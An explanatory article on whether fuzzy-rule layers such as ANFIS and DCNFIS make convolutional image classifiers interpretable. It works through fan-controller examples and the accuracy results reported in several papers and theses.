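# Can fuzzy-logic layers make convolutional networks interpretable?

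## What are fuzzy rules, and why might they make a network interpretable?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that sorts images into classes, such as "sneaker" or "ankle boot", by passing the pixels through many layers of arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the numbers used in this arithmetic. People can inspect these numbers, but there may be millions of them, and they provide no usable explanation of why the network classified one image as a sneaker and another as a boot.

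Over roughly the past decade, some researchers have tried to ease this problem with fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics from the 1960s for reasoning with vague words such as "warm" or "tall". They replace the last layers of the network, which choose the class, with a set of IF-THEN rules. A set of rules that is trained together with the rest of the network is called a fuzzy layer. People can read rules, so a network that ends in rules ought to be easier to understand. How well this argument holds depends a good deal on what the rules are about and what one means by "interpretable".

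### Fuzzy sets

An object is either in an ordinary set or outside it. For example, the set of numbers greater than 6 includes 7 but not 5. Many everyday classes have less definite boundaries. Lotfi Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965), which founded the field, gave the example of the class of animals, which plainly includes dogs and excludes rocks but leaves starfish and bacteria in doubt. Zadeh proposed letting things belong to a set by degrees. A fuzzy set has a membership function, which gives each object a number between 0 (fully outside) and 1 (fully inside). For the fuzzy set of "numbers much greater than 1", he suggested a membership of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He described such a choice as precise but subjective, since someone else could choose a different membership function for the same words without making a mistake.

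*Towards Human Understandable Explainable AI*, by Hani Hagras, gives the example of a bank that wants to separate low incomes from high ones. With ordinary sets, the bank must pick a threshold, say $100,000, so an income of $99,999 is low and one of $100,001 is high. With two overlapping fuzzy sets, the change is gradual, and an income of $150,000 is "low" to degree 0.3 and "high" to degree 0.7.

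These degrees describe how well a word fits, though they are easily mistaken for probabilities. The bank knows the income exactly, so no chance is involved, and Zadeh insisted that the notion was not statistical at all. Hagras does offer an interpretation based on counts, in which 7 out of 10 people would call $150,000 high, but that count reflects how people use the word "high" rather than any uncertainty about the income.

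In the networks that matter here the membership function is usually a bell curve with two adjustable numbers, a centre *c* and a width *σ*. Jang and Sun (1995), in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, write it as

membership of *x* = exp(−((*x* − *c*)/*σ*)²).

The value is 1 at the centre and falls on both sides. If "warm" has its centre at 26 °C and a width of 5 °C, a room at 22.4 °C is warm to degree 0.6.

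### Rules, and a fan that follows two of them

A fuzzy rule has an IF part, the antecedent, and a THEN part, the consequent. Suppose a fan controller has two:

- Rule 1: IF the room is warm and humid THEN run the fan at 80%.
- Rule 2: IF the room is cool THEN run the fan at 20%.

The thermometer and the humidity sensor give readings that make the room warm to degree 0.6, humid to degree 0.5 and cool to degree 0.1. The controller first works out how strongly each rule applies, which is the rule's firing strength. For a rule with two conditions it multiplies the memberships, so rule 1 fires at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Rule 2 has one condition and fires at 0.1. The controller then averages the two recommended speeds and weights each by its firing strength:

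(0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 20) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 26 / 0.4 = 65%.

A person can see from this why the fan runs at 65%. The room is fairly warm and somewhat humid, so rule 1 has three quarters of the weight, and rule 2 lowers the speed a little because the room still counts as slightly cool.

Multiplication is one of several ways to compute AND. Zadeh took the smaller of the two memberships as the basic version and listed the product as an alternative. With the minimum, rule 1 would fire at 0.5 and the fan would run at 70%. The words of a rule therefore don't determine the output on their own, because it also depends on the curves that define those words and the arithmetic used for AND.

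Rules also differ in what follows THEN. Jang and Sun describe the older kind, which goes back to Ebrahim Mamdani's attempt to control a steam engine and boiler with rules taken from experienced operators. In a Mamdani rule, the consequent (the part after THEN) is itself a fuzzy set, as in "THEN the fan is fast". If the rule has a firing strength of 0.3, the system cuts off the top of the "fast" curve at height 0.3. It then overlays the cut-off curves from all the rules to form one shape. Controlling the motor requires a single number, so a further step, defuzzification, converts the shape into one, most often by finding the balance point of the area under it.

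A Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) rule has a formula after THEN. The formula can be a constant, as with the fan's 80% and 20%, or a linear function of the inputs, such as "THEN speed = 2 × temperature + 0.5 × humidity". Each rule then yields a number, so a weighted average can replace defuzzification and takes much less computation. But a linear formula is less readable than a word like "fast", and it becomes hard to understand when there are dozens or hundreds of inputs. In classification, the formula gives a score for a class, and the system picks the class with the highest score.

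### ANFIS: a network made of rules

A person can write the fan's rules by hand and adjust the curves until the room feels right. That stops being practical when there are many rules, or when nobody knows what the right rules are. A neural network has the opposite trouble, since it can set its own numbers from data but leaves them unreadable. Jyh-Shing Roger Jang's adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system (ANFIS), from 1993, was an attempt to get both advantages. It is a TSK system that Jang laid out as a network of five layers, so that the usual training methods for neural networks could tune the rules. The fan controller passes through the layers like this:

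1. The first layer holds the membership functions and turns the sensor readings into degrees: warm 0.6, humid 0.5, cool 0.1.
2. The second layer multiplies the degrees that belong to the same rule, which gives the firing strengths 0.3 and 0.1.
3. The third layer divides each firing strength by their total, which gives 0.75 and 0.25.
4. The fourth layer multiplies these shares by the output of each rule: 0.75 × 80 = 60 and 0.25 × 20 = 5.
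5. The fifth layer adds the results: 65.

Training changes only the parameters of the curves, in the first layer, and the numbers in the consequents, in the fourth. Jang and Sun alternate between adjusting the two groups. While the curves stay fixed, the output depends linearly on the numbers in the consequents, so least squares can find their best values directly. Gradient descent then adjusts the curves by moving each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error.

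ANFIS was tested on a standard forecasting problem, a series of values that looks erratic but is generated by a fixed equation. It had to predict a later value from four earlier ones. Two fuzzy sets for each input gave 16 rules with 104 adjustable numbers, 24 in the curves and 80 in the consequents. The error, relative to the spread of the series, was 0.007. An ordinary neural network with about 540 adjustable numbers had reached 0.02. The result made ANFIS attractive for forecasting, but the test did not measure whether anyone could understand the 16 rules.

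Training can also make a curve match its name less well. Suppose the person in the room always turns the fan up from 65% to 68%. Training can remove this error by raising the speed in rule 1 from 80% to 84%, or by moving the centre of "warm" from 26 °C to about 24.8 °C. Both changes give the same output, but the second slightly changes the meaning of "warm". Over many examples, a curve may move far from the original meaning of its name, and nothing in the basic training method prevents this. A related problem can arise when designers skip the division in the third layer to save computation, as some do. Jang and Sun warned that the membership functions could then lose their linguistic meaning unless the firing strengths add up to nearly 1.

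The number of rules is a more obvious obstacle. If a designer writes one rule for every combination of fuzzy sets, ten inputs with two sets each need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. A guide to the ANFIS software, *Frequently Asked Questions*, recommends that method only for fewer than six inputs. For larger problems, it recommends grouping the training examples into clusters and building the rules around the clusters.

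### Why the inputs from an image have no names

The fan's rules are readable partly because their input comes from a thermometer that someone chose to install, so we know it is a temperature. No one decided in advance what the numbers reaching the last layers of a convolutional network would measure.

The early and middle layers of the network slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results, so a high total marks a patch that resembles the filter's pattern. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, and layers in between shrink the result. Together these layers form the convolutional base, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The remaining layers, called the classifier, use the features to choose the class.

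No one specifies what a feature should represent. Training keeps whatever filters reduce the number of wrong answers, so a feature's value might rise when the image contains laces, a dark diagonal edge, or some mixture that has no name. A feature may also be informative only in combination with others. A fuzzy rule that uses these features has the form "IF feature 1 is about 0.8 and feature 2 is about 0.1 THEN the class is sneaker". This is the same structure as the fan rules, but the conditions refer to numbered features instead of the warmth of the room.

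### The case for fuzzy layers

The argument for fuzzy systems is reasonable, and much of it concerns language. Hagras observes that drivers think the gap is small, the road is a bit slippery and they had better slow down, rather than thinking in rules like "if the car ahead is less than 2.5 metres away and the road is 10% slippery, cut speed by 25%". They could not give exact figures for "small" or "a bit slippery", yet they can drive and talk about driving. A fuzzy rule keeps the loose wording and attaches it to definite arithmetic. In Hagras's lending example, a person with a high income who owns a home and has lived at the same address for a long time is a good customer. A loan officer without training in machine learning could read that rule, object to it, or add another for a situation missing from the bank's past data.

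Hagras adds that several rules usually apply at once, some supporting a decision and others opposing it. He thinks this is closer to how people weigh a case than a single rule with hard limits. The fan is a simple example of several rules applying at once.

He acknowledges that fuzzy systems with many inputs can produce many long rules, and he thinks they then become black boxes too. He therefore favors keeping the rules short. He cites systems he helped develop for financial data, which used small sets of rules with three to six conditions each, even when the data had thousands of inputs. He reports that they were also much more accurate than C4.5, a common method for building decision trees. These results are encouraging for fuzzy rules in general, but they are weaker support for fuzzy layers in image networks, because columns of financial data, such as income or home ownership, already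 have names.

The structure of a fuzzy network may also make it easier to interpret. *Fuzzy neural networks*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, emphasises that each adjustable number has a role in some rule. It either shapes a curve that represents a label or sets how much a rule adds to the output. An expert can therefore check whether the rules make physical sense and remove the ones that do not. A single weight in the middle of an ordinary network cannot be checked in this way.

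Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues (2023), in *DCNFIS*, apply the argument to images. Their deep convolutional neuro-fuzzy inference system (DCNFIS) keeps the convolutional base of an existing network and uses a modified ANFIS as the classifier. They worry that people will be slow to trust a system whose knowledge is spread over an enormous number of connection weights. They therefore want transparency, which they define as how easily a human can understand the algorithm directly, without an explanation produced afterwards. They argue that ANFIS is suitable because its layers match the steps of a fuzzy rule system one for one, so a trained ANFIS translates directly into a rule base. ANFIS can also, in theory, approximate any continuous function, so it should be able to do whatever the layers it replaces did.

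### Four things "interpretable" can mean

A trained ANFIS does translate into rules, but "interpretable" can mean at least four things here, and a system may be interpretable in one sense and not in the others.

In the weakest sense, a network is interpretable if someone can write its rules down. Every ANFIS meets this standard by construction. But Jang and Sun point out that, under minor conditions, a TSK system with constant consequents computes the same function as a radial basis function network, a neural network whose units respond most strongly to inputs near a certain point. The same parameters can therefore be read as a rule base or as an ordinary network, and the words in the rules come from whoever labels the curves.

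A stronger sense of interpretability requires that a person understand the rules. Whether they do depends on the reader, the number of rules, the number of conditions in each rule, and whether the inputs mean anything to the reader. The fan's two rules are easy to understand. A thousand rules about the fan would probably be too hard to understand, and so might a single rule about two hundred nameless features. Only a study with readers can show whether people understand a given system's rules.

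The word can also mean that the explanation is faithful, which is the degree to which it reflects what the model computes to reach its output. A built-in explanation is more likely to be faithful because one reads it from the parts that make the decision. The fan controller, for example, has no hidden mechanism besides its two rules. A post-hoc explanation comes from another method after the model has produced its output. One example is a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels said to have influenced a decision. Rules can be post-hoc as well, so an explanation is not built-in just because it is a rule. Hagras describes a technique by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that treats a model as a closed box and searches for an IF-THEN rule under which its prediction stays nearly constant, for instance that the model will almost always predict a salary under $50,000 for someone with no education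 beyond high school.

A built-in rule can lose its faithfulness when someone simplifies it for display, because the reader no longer sees the exact rule that produced the answer. For example, the display might show only the word "high" in place of a curve with its centre at 0.83 and a width of 0.11, or only the top three of a rule's two hundred conditions.

Faithfulness is hard to measure, so researchers often report fidelity instead. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an explaining model gives the same output as the model it explains. If a set of rules agrees with a network on 95 images out of 100, its fidelity is 95%. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. For example, a fan controller might read only humidity, in a town where humid days are nearly always warm. A rule that mentions only temperature would predict the fan's behaviour on nearly every day of the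 year but would be wrong about the cause. The rule would fail on the first cool, humid day. Some authors treat faithfulness and fidelity as synonyms. Hagras, who reports the views of Ribeiro and his colleagues, uses "local fidelity" for an explanation that matches the model's behaviour near one particular input. Such an explanation may fail elsewhere, and it is often hard to know how far from that input it still holds.

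Finally, one may want the explanation to cover the whole network, from the pixels to the class. Rules in a fuzzy layer can be perfectly faithful about the step from features to class, but they don't describe how the convolutional base computed those features from the image. Yeganejou and colleagues acknowledge that the translation into rules applies only to the direct inputs of ANFIS, which are the outputs of the last convolutional layer. Xception, the network they used for their experiments on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, has 36 convolutional layers before the fuzzy layer.

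## How is a fuzzy layer built into a convolutional network?

Replacing a network's last layers with fuzzy rules requires deciding how many rules to use, how to obtain their membership curves, and whether to keep training the convolutional base once the rules are in place. Between 2018 and 2023, groups at the universities of Alberta and Sheffield made quite different choices. The earliest approach left the network unchanged and fitted the fuzzy part afterwards.

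### Clusters fitted to a finished network

*Interpretable Deep Convolutional Fuzzy Networks* (Yeganejou, 2018), a master's thesis supervised by Scott Dick at Alberta, starts with a network that already worked. Yeganejou and Dick published a version of the method in the same year. For handwritten digits, the network was a variant of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. Its first convolutional layer makes six filtered copies of the image, called feature maps. A pooling layer then shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. A second convolutional layer makes 16 maps of 14 × 14 values, and an ordinary classifier follows.

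Yeganejou trained this whole network, including its ordinary classifier. He then ran the images through it again and saved the 16 maps, which gave 3,136 numbers for each image. Next, he dropped redundant maps and compressed the rest, using standard methods that shorten a list of numbers while keeping as much of its structure as possible. The fuzzy part of the system received only the compressed list.

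It sorted the images with fuzzy c-means, a method that divides points into clusters and lets each point belong to several of them by degrees. The method starts with provisional memberships. It computes the centre of each cluster as an average of all the points, in which points with a high membership count for more. It then works out new memberships from the distances to these centres, and repeats both steps until little changes. With the usual setting, the membership of a point in cluster *j* is

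(1/*d*ⱼ²) / (1/*d*₁² + 1/*d*₂² + …),

where *d*ⱼ is the distance from the point to the centre of that cluster. A point at distance 1 from one centre and 2 from the other belongs to the clusters to degrees 0.8 and 0.2.

Unlike the fan controller's degrees, a point's memberships here always add up to 1. A point at distances 100 and 200 also gets 0.8 and 0.2. A high membership therefore shows only that the image is nearer to one cluster than to the others. The image may still be far from all of them, as a smudge that resembles no digit would be.

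Fuzzy c-means measures distance the same way in every direction, so its clusters are round. Yeganejou also tried Gustafson-Kessel clustering, which gives each cluster its own measure of distance, so clusters can be stretched and tilted ellipsoids. This requires inverting a matrix for every cluster, which would be very slow with thousands of features. That is the main reason for compressing the features.

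The clusters still need class labels. Yeganejou assigned each training image to the cluster in which it had the highest membership, then gave each cluster the most common label among its images. In the thesis's example, a cluster with 20 triangles, 6 squares and 3 circles becomes a triangle cluster. A new image gets the label of the cluster in which it has the highest membership. Yeganejou used either 10 or 100 clusters. Even with 10 clusters for ten digits, a digit may not be the most common in any cluster, in which case the classifier can never predict it.

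One can read each cluster as a rule, "IF the features are close to centre 4 THEN the digit is a 7", though Yeganejou explained the clusters with pictures of their medoids. A larger problem is that the convolutional base learned its features for a different classifier, which the system then discards. That classifier could work without the images of a digit forming a compact cloud around one point. If they form two clouds, or a long one that overlaps its neighbour, the clustering cannot correct this, because it does not change the filters. The clusters were somewhat less accurate than the original network.

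### A rule layer trained with the network

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, presented at a conference in 2018, Xi and Panoutsos (2019) built fuzzy rules into the network before training it. Their network for handwritten digits has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a pooling layer that outputs 9,216 numbers. An ordinary fully connected layer condenses these into 64, 32 or 16 features. The rules refer only to these features, each of which depends on a weighted sum of all 9,216 numbers.

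The rule layer is a radial basis function network, a type that Jang and Sun had shown to be equivalent to a TSK system with constant consequents. Xi and Panoutsos tried between 3 and 15 rules. Each rule has a bell curve for every feature, and the layer calculates its output in the same way as the fan controller. The output is a single number, which is rounded to the nearest whole number to give the class, so 4.8 means the digit 5.

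That last step places the classes on a line. *Deep Learning Systems with Linguistic Interpretability in Manufacturing Image Classifications* (Xi, 2023), a doctoral thesis, used the same design on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Sneakers are class 7, bags class 8 and ankle boots class 9. Suppose an image looks half like a sneaker and half like an ankle boot, so that a rule with the constant 7 and a rule with the constant 9 get equal weight. The output is 8, and the system classifies the image as a bag. A model with three rules has only three constants, so it can reach most of the ten classes only by such blending. A rule's consequent is therefore a position on the line and need not match any class.

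During training, gradient descent adjusts the rules and the filters together. Rounding the output would prevent this, because a small change in the output usually leaves the rounded number unchanged, giving gradient descent no direction to follow. Xi therefore rounds only when testing. Training minimises cross-entropy, a measure of error for probabilities, according to Xi and Panoutsos, but squared error, which suits a single number better, according to the thesis.

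The initial centres are also hard to choose. The designer of the fan controller can put the centre of "warm" at 26 °C because everyone knows roughly what warm is, but a convolutional network's features do not measure anything before it is trained. Xi drew the centres at random between 0 and 1, started the widths at 0.3 and kept them between 0.2 and 0.6. According to the thesis, the outcome is sensitive to these initial values.

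Later in the thesis, Xi replaced the single output number with one rule for each of the ten classes, giving each class its own score. This model was harder to train. It did not learn when the centres and widths could both change, so Xi fixed the widths at 0.3. Even then, the cross-entropy on the test digits stayed at about 1.50 with 64 features, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary classifier. Xi took this as a sign that many rules were firing at once.

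The cross-entropy may instead reflect the narrow range of the scores, since a firing strength lies between 0 and 1. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the right class's rule fires at 1 and the other nine at 0, softmax gives that class a probability of only *e*/(*e* + 9) = 0.23. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of that probability, 1.46, and it cannot go lower. If a wrong rule fires at 1 and the rest at 0, it is 2.46. Xi's model classified 95.7% of the digits correctly, so if one rule always fired at 1 and the rest at 0, the average would be 1.50, which is what Xi measured. The rules were therefore probably quite decisive, even though the narrow range of the scores kept the cross-entropy high.

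### DCNFIS: one rule for each class

The Alberta group had meanwhile developed a similar layout with a wider range of scores. Yeganejou and colleagues outlined DCNFIS at a conference in 2022 and described it fully in the 2023 paper. The modified ANFIS in DCNFIS has one rule per class, and each rule has its own bell curve for every feature, so a network with 512 features and ten classes has ten rules and 5,120 curves.

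This avoids the rapid growth in the number of rules that comes from writing one for every combination of fuzzy sets, but the rules have no shared terms. If the fan controller had twenty rules, "warm" could mean the same thing in all of them, whereas in DCNFIS the curve for feature 1 in the sneaker rule is unrelated to the curve for feature 1 in the boot rule.

An image passes through the layer in four steps. Let *x*ⱼ be the value of feature *j*, and let *i* number the rules.

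1. **Log membership.** For each rule and feature, the layer computes −½ *β*ᵢⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *μ*ᵢⱼ)². Here *μ* is the centre of the curve and *β* sets how narrow it is. The result is the natural logarithm of the membership. It is 0 at the centre, where the membership is 1, and becomes more negative with distance.
2. **Log firing strength.** The layer adds up the log memberships of each rule over all the features. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the memberships themselves, so this is the usual firing strength on a logarithmic scale.
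3. **Score.** To this sum the layer adds a linear term, Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ, which is the consequent of the rule. *W* holds one weight for each feature and *b* is a constant.
4. **Probability.** Softmax turns the scores of all the rules into probabilities that add up to 1.

The curve is the same bell as before, with *β* in place of the width *σ*. A *β* of 1 corresponds to a *σ* of √2, or about 1.4.

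As a worked example, suppose a network has two features and two classes, an image gives *x* = (1, 2), and every *β* is 1. Rule 1 has centres at (1, 1) and weights *W* = (0.5, 0). Rule 2 has centres at (3, 2) and weights *W* = (0, 0.5). Both constants *b* are 0.

| Step | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log membership of feature 1 | −½ (1 − 1)² = 0 | −½ (1 − 3)² = −2 |
| Log membership of feature 2 | −½ (2 − 1)² = −0.5 | −½ (2 − 2)² = 0 |
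| Log firing strength | −0.5 | −2 |
| Linear term | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Score | 0 | −1 |
| Probability | 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73 | 0.37 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.27 |

The number 0.37 is *e*⁻¹. The network chooses the class of rule 1, giving it a probability of 0.73. The image fits both rules perfectly on one feature, but on the other it is twice as far from the centre of rule 2 as from that of rule 1, and squaring the distance makes the penalty four times as large. Without the linear terms, the probability would have been 0.82, so the IF parts of the rules favour rule 1 more strongly than the final answer does. Someone who read only those parts would identify the chosen class but overestimate its probability.

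### Why DCNFIS uses logarithms and addition

Yeganejou and colleagues say they use logarithms for numerical stability in the tails of the curves. Suppose a rule has 512 conditions and an image meets each one to degree 0.8, which is a good fit. The rule's firing strength is the product, 0.8⁵¹², or about 10⁻⁵⁰. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. If this happens to every rule, the next step of ordinary ANFIS divides zero by zero. On the logarithmic scale, the same firing strength is about −114, which the 32-bit format can easily represent.

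The logarithms also remove the upper limit on class probabilities that hindered Xi's version. The log firing strength has no lower bound, so softmax can give one class a probability close to 1.

An ordinary ANFIS multiplies the firing strength by the linear term, while DCNFIS adds the two. Yeganejou and colleagues say that this lets them train the rules together with a deep convolutional base without exploding gradients, meaning corrections so large that training breaks down. If the layer multiplied the linear term by a log firing strength of −114, a small change in a single weight in *W* would move the score 114 times as far as it does under addition. The factor would be even larger for an image far from the centre of a rule. Because a log firing strength is never positive, multiplication would also make a larger linear term lower the score instead of raising it.

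The change affects what the rules mean, however, because DCNFIS takes the logarithm of the firing strength but not of the linear term. Yeganejou and colleagues argue that the classes should come out in the same order as in the original ANFIS because logarithms preserve order, but that would be right if they took the logarithm of both. In the example above, if the first weight of rule 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the linear terms are 0.2 and 1. The original ANFIS would multiply these by the firing strengths, 0.61 and 0.14, to give 0.12 and 0.14, so rule 2 wins. DCNFIS adds −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 and −2 + 1 = −1, so rule 1 wins. DCNFIS is therefore a different fuzzy classifier from the 1993 system, and a reader who applies the textbook ANFIS formula to its rules can get the wrong class.

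### How training moves the rules and the features

Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, adjusts everything in DCNFIS from the first filter to the last rule. Jang and Sun instead alternated between least squares and gradient descent to train ANFIS. In most of their experiments, Yeganejou and colleagues ran Adam for 200 passes through the training images.

To raise the score of a rule, training moves the centre *μ* towards the feature value *x*, in proportion to *β* times the distance between them. This correction also propagates back into the convolutional base, where it changes the filters so that *x* moves towards *μ*. The linear term adds a further correction of size *W*. In the worked example, if the image belongs to the class of rule 1, training moves the rule's second centre up from 1 and the second feature down from 2.

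The base thus learns to map images of a class to points near that class's centres, which the clustering in Yeganejou's thesis could not train it to do. This probably makes the rules fit better, but it does not make the features easier to name.

The rules can also be attached to a base that has already been trained. For ImageNet, Yeganejou and colleagues took an Xception network that others had trained, froze its convolutional layers, and trained only the new fuzzy classifier. In a separate experiment, they trained the whole architecture from random starting values. In the frozen version, the rules again adapt to features learned for another classifier, though here gradient descent shapes the curves instead of clustering.

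For a small problem, the fuzzy layer adds a modest number of parameters. An ordinary final layer also has the weights *W* and constants *b*, so the new parameters are one *μ* and one *β* for each feature in each rule, or 10,240 with ten classes and 512 features. This count grows with the number of classes, and Yeganejou and colleagues put the fuzzy classifier at 4 million parameters for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

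### Fuzzy operations elsewhere in a network

Many other networks with "fuzzy" in their names have no rules at the end, which matters to anyone who wants an explanation. Yeganejou and colleagues distinguish neuro-fuzzy systems, whose layers follow the steps of fuzzy inference, from fuzzy neural networks, which keep the usual architecture and make some of its operations fuzzy.

Fuzzy pooling is a typical example. An ordinary pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its largest value or its average. The version in *Image Classification using Fuzzy Pooling in Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) first computes how strongly each value in the window belongs to each of three fuzzy sets. It then combines the memberships within each set, keeps the set with the highest total, and converts the result back into an ordinary number. This is meant to handle noise in the image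 better.

Some researchers have applied fuzzy logic to single units by deriving the activation function, the curve that converts a unit's total input into its output, from fuzzy sets. Others make the input fuzzy before the network receives it. *Fuzzy Convolution Neural Networks for Tabular Data Classification* (2024) turns the columns of a table into fuzzy memberships, draws these as images, and trains standard image networks on them.

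A fuzzy pooling layer passes numbers to the next layer, as ordinary pooling does, and an ordinary classifier still picks the class at the end. The network therefore contains no rule base that a person could read, with statements such as "IF … THEN the class is sneaker."

*Introducing Fuzzy Layers for Deep Learning* (2020) uses "fuzzy layer" broadly, for any layer, anywhere in the network, that combines its inputs by a fuzzy method. In *A Deep neuro-fuzzy network for image classification*, Yazdanbakhsh and Dick (2020) derived both a pooling operation and an inference operation from TSK systems. They called the result the first deep neuro-fuzzy network with end-to-end training, although Xi and Panoutsos had already trained rules and filters together. When inference happens in the middle of a network, a rule's conclusion is a number for the next layer, which is even harder to put into words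 than a conclusion about a class.

### Fuzzy classifiers in 2025 and 2026

In *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures*, Shankar, Dogga and Cohen (2026) attached the DCNFIS design to three image networks: a simple convolutional one, one based on the older VGG architecture, and ResNet18, a widely used network with 512 features before its classifier. They tested whether the fuzzy classifier makes a network harder to fool with deliberately altered images, and found that this depends on the network.

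Shankar and colleagues describe their architecture as identical to DCNFIS, but they use 20 rules for every dataset, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There are too few rules to give each class its own, so a further step has to turn the 20 rule outputs into 100 scores. This makes the link between rules and classes less direct than in DCNFIS.

Other recent image classifiers contain fuzzy rules of a different kind. *GAFR-Net* (2026) combines fuzzy rules with a graph attention network, which lets each item draw on related items, to classify breast cancer images. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) extracts rules from the features of an existing model for images of the digestive tract.

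In *HQFNN* (2025), which runs partly on simulated or real quantum circuits, the rule layer is a small filter that slides along the list of memberships. The paper treats the filter's output as already containing IF-THEN relationships. But training produces a handful of filter weights, the same for every channel, and a classification layer follows the filter. Turning those weights into an IF-THEN sentence would take some work.

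The most recent model based on DCNFIS uses data from a ship's engines instead of images. *Explainable Predictive Condition-based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Systems using Fuzzy Logic* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues, September 2026) uses a network to predict whether a frigate's gas turbine or its compressor has started to wear out. The data are simulated sensor readings for 11,934 combinations of speed and wear. The network has no convolutional layers because its input is a short list of measurements. Several dense layers turn these into features, and a fuzzy classifier based on the 2022 and 2023 DCNFIS papers makes the decision.

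Its membership function is more general than the bell curves above. For each rule, the layer computes exp(−‖*Ax* + *b*‖), where *x* is the whole list of features, the matrix *A* stretches and rotates it, *b* shifts it, and the bars denote the length of the result. A rule can therefore cover a tilted region of any proportions, much as a cluster can in Gustafson-Kessel clustering. But the formula no longer splits into one membership per feature, so a rule can't be written in the familiar form "feature 1 is A and feature 2 is B". It can only measure how close the features, taken together, are to a certain point.

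The rules that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues print for engineers come from a separate fuzzy decision tree. For each new reading, their system collects similar readings from the data and fits a tree to the network's predictions for them. Each path through the tree gives a rule. One rule, with a confidence of 0.97, is that the compressor is degraded if the air leaving it has a medium temperature and the gas generator is turning at high speed. An engineer can follow this at once because both conditions refer to instruments on the ship.

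These rules are post-hoc, even though the system's own last layer consists of fuzzy rules. Two of the six printed rules have identical wording but different confidences, 0.77 and 0.56. Unless this is a misprint, the words "low" and "medium" leave out whatever distinguishes the two.

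## Does the fuzzy layer cost accuracy?

Researchers often assume that a readable model will be less accurate than an unreadable one. This is plausible because a readable model has few parts and a prescribed form, which limits the patterns it can represent. A fuzzy layer might avoid this limit because the convolutional base, which does most of the computation, keeps its usual form. Yeganejou and colleagues say DCNFIS improves transparency "without sacrificing accuracy".

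To test whether the fuzzy layer lowers accuracy, one can train two networks that differ only in their last layers and count how many new images each classifies correctly. Because training starts from random values, the same design can score differently from run to run, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each.

### Handwritten digits

Xi and Panoutsos made this comparison on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained on 50,000 images, used 10,000 to decide when to stop training and tested on another 10,000. They ran each design ten times and tried seven numbers of rules. Xi later repeated the experiment with other settings, including a different permitted range for the widths of the curves. The table gives the average test accuracy, in per cent, with the best number of rules.

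| Features | Ordinary, 2018 | Fuzzy, 2018 | Ordinary, thesis | Fuzzy, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.06 | 96.92 | 99.05 | 97.52 |
| 32 | 98.98 | 93.11 | 98.88 | 95.77 |
| 16 | 98.66 | 67.90 | 98.37 | 78.57 |

(The text of the thesis gives 97.12% as the test accuracy with 32 features, but that is the accuracy on the training images.)

In Xi and Panoutsos's 2018 tests with 64 features, the fuzzy network misread an average of 308 of the 10,000 test digits, and the ordinary one misread 94. The gap is only about two percentage points, but the fuzzy network made over three times as many errors, so Xi and Panoutsos were generous in concluding that it performs as well as ordinary networks of similar size. With 16 features, the counts were 3,210 and 134. The ordinary network loses little accuracy with fewer features, so 16 numbers must be able to carry enough information to tell the digits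 apart, and the loss comes with the fuzzy layer.

The loss of accuracy seems to come from training that fails to find good rules the layer could represent, rather than from a shortage of rules. In the 2018 experiment with 32 features, accuracy fell from 93.11% with five rules to 73.01% with 15. Yet a network with 15 rules can do anything that one with five can, because using three copies of each rule leaves the weighted average unchanged. The accuracy of the ten runs with 15 rules also had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, which could happen if, for example, eight runs went fairly well and two never got beyond guessing.

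Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, was harder. The best fuzzy networks in Xi's thesis reached 84.70% accuracy with 64 features and 62.69% with 16, compared with 92.34% and 90.73% for the ordinary network.

### How much of the loss was due to training?

The later chapters of the thesis help answer this, although Xi draws a somewhat different conclusion from them. They use the version with one rule for each class. At first, this version clipped every feature, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Clipping can stall gradient descent for the same reason rounding does. Xi later replaced it with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that also keeps values between 0 and 1 but is never flat.

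In the same chapter, Xi gave the fuzzy network a head start. The base came from an ordinary network that was already trained, and fuzzy c-means supplied the first centres of the rules. Training then continued as usual. These are the average test accuracies on MNIST:

| Features | Ordinary, clipped | Fuzzy, clipped | Ordinary, sigmoid | Fuzzy, sigmoid | Fuzzy, sigmoid and head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
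| 64 | 98.34 | 95.72 | 99.10 | 99.01 | 98.91 |
| 32 | 97.25 | 81.14 | 98.98 | 98.71 | 98.73 |
| 16 | 90.23 | 61.26 | 98.62 | 96.28 | 98.26 |

Xi compares the last column with the clipped fuzzy network and credits the improvement to the head start. But the fuzzy network with a sigmoid and no head start closed most of the gap, and the sigmoid is the only change to the model that Xi mentions. The head start made a clear difference only with 16 features. Either way, a rule layer can classify digits almost as well as an ordinary layer, so most of the earlier loss in accuracy came from poor training.

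On Fashion-MNIST with 64 features, the fuzzy network with the head start came within 0.7 points of the ordinary network (91.79% against 92.44%). With 16 features, it was still 12.5 points behind. The fuzzy layer itself may reduce accuracy when there are few features and the classes are hard to separate, or the training may need more work.

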